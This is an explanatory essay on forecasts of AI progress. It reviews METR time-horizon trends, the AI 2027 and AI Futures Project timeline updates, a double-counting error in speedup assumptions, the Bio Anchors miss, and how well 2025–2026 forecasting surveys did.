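*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a company will develop a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast was made for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress surges. Lifland and Jurkovic had to choose a trend to extend. They considered METR's doubling times of 7 and 3.5 months, along with 2.5 months from SWE-bench Verified, and settled on 4.5 months. An average of METR's two figures alone would equal 4.5 months if the more recent one, 3.5 months, had a weight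 of about 70%.

They also gave a 40% to 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. One of their reasons was the same 2024 speedup. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, growth from 5 to 167 hours takes 19 months under this assumption instead of 23. The assumption matters much more for distant targets, because any number of doublings fits within 45 months. The few models released since 2024 therefore shortened the forecast twice, by raising the starting pace and by supporting the idea that the pace would keep rising. Using them both ways is reasonable if 2024 was part of a continuing acceleration, but not if the slope changed only once.

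The same forecasters later built a more detailed model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts from METR's trend, then adjusts for slower growth in computing power, AI's help with research, and the possibility that horizons become easier to double as they lengthen. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Eli Lifland. Both forecasters cited METR's revised task suite and newer models' results.

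Their forecasts for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, also moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The doubling time explains only part of the change. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one, which brings the forecast forward by about six months if horizons double every four months.

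By August, the forecasters had added two methods that don't depend on the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need. One new method uses revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, and that the level needed was 20x. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, although the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their views.

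80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, uses the faster trend alone. It starts from three-hour tasks at 80% reliability and projects month-long tasks in 2028. With a seven-month doubling time, the same calculation puts month-long tasks in early 2030.

### Counting an acceleration twice

A fitted slope already includes any help that AI gave researchers during the period. A forecaster who multiplies that slope by the full speedup expected in the future counts the existing help twice. The correct calculation is

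future pace = current pace × (future speedup / current speedup)

Suppose the ECI is rising 15 points a year, AI already makes progress 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and we expect that factor to reach 2. The future pace is then 15 × 2 / 1.2, or 25 points a year. Doubling the current slope to 30 would count AI's existing help twice. If AI already makes progress 1.8 times as fast, the future pace is only about 17 points a year. The error from double counting was small for slopes fitted to 2024, when AI gave researchers little help, but it could be large for slopes fitted to 2026.

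The AI Futures forecasters found a version of this mistake in their own model. They had treated the current pace as what human researchers would achieve alone, then projected future progress from a trajectory that included AI's help. This made their forecast for automated coders too early, so they corrected it in the August update.

Assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research can also affect a forecast more than the choice of trend does. A bug in the AI 2027 code overstated this speedup for the period before a superhuman coder arrives. In one example, it gave a factor of 3.06 where the intended formula gave 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug made their median forecast about nine months too early. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor did, mainly because it treated AI's effect on research differently.

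### Why Bio Anchors was too late

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a forecast of when AI would match human abilities. Cotra compared the computation needed for such a system, estimated partly from the human brain, with the computation developers would be able to afford. The central estimate was in the 2050s, which many forecasters now think is too late.

Scott Alexander doubts that the 2024 break explains the error. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), he describes the break as a "kink" in time horizons, which Cotra's model did not use, and considers it too small to matter much in a calculation that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

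A larger error was in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms). Cotra's assumptions implied growth of 3.6x a year, but the actual figure was about 10.7x. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at the first rate and 11.7 years at the second. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of the assumed 1.3 times. Putting the measured rates into a 2023 update of the model moves its forecast from 2043 to 2030 without any break in the trend. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation such an AI needs, and that Cotra got this badly wrong.

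Alexander's argument applies to a forecast made in 2020, but a forecaster starting today can't ignore the break, because a lasting doubling of the pace would halve the remaining time.

### What forecasters expected for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, after the apparent break but before anyone had measured it well. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

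The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The group was unusual, and most of its members probably already expected rapid progress.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
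|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

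The FrontierMath median was less accurate than it looks. During the survey, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterward. These errors largely canceled out in the combined median.

Outdated starting values contributed to the two largest underestimates. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they gave respondents a Cybench score of 35% without knowing that o1 had already reached 45%. Adding the 27-point gain respondents expected to the correct score would have halved the error. The starting revenue figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the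 correct starting value. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so respondents also underestimated the growth rate.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, compared with 58% for revenue. Good coverage on five related benchmarks in one year is limited evidence of skill.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median respondent correctly thought increases were more likely than not for cybersecurity and autonomy. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the median forecast was only 30%, but Epoch AI counts that increase as having happened. Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI changed its rating system.

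People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate at forecasting benchmark scores as those who expected it later, so one year of scores did little to show which group was right about the longer term.

### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey despite overestimating nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The long-term trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the pace had changed. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra then guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

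The same January post predicted that the top ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of December. That is roughly a year of growth at the faster pace, while the pace before April 2024 would have given about 163. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 5 points higher in November, so the forecast from the faster trend was closer but still too low.

Cotra had also listed ten practical tasks, from playing video games to organizing a wedding. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule, while video and event planning were roughly on schedule. Cotra notes that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI.

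Other forecasters expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. Those forecasts imply a doubling time of about seven months, almost exactly the same as in the long trend. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours.

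Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model before the survey opened, so the starting value was out of date again. 80,000 Hours still gives about three hours for September, but by then METR had few tasks hard enough to show further progress. The experts also expected the first eight-hour horizon in 2030, although even if the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027.

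AI 2027, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. By August 2026, its forecasters estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but it has no final results yet because its questions cover the whole year. One question is what METR's time horizon doubling time will be in 2026. People can also bet on this in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, where traders in March put a 70% probability on a doubling time below 4.5 months and 8% on one above 6.5 months.
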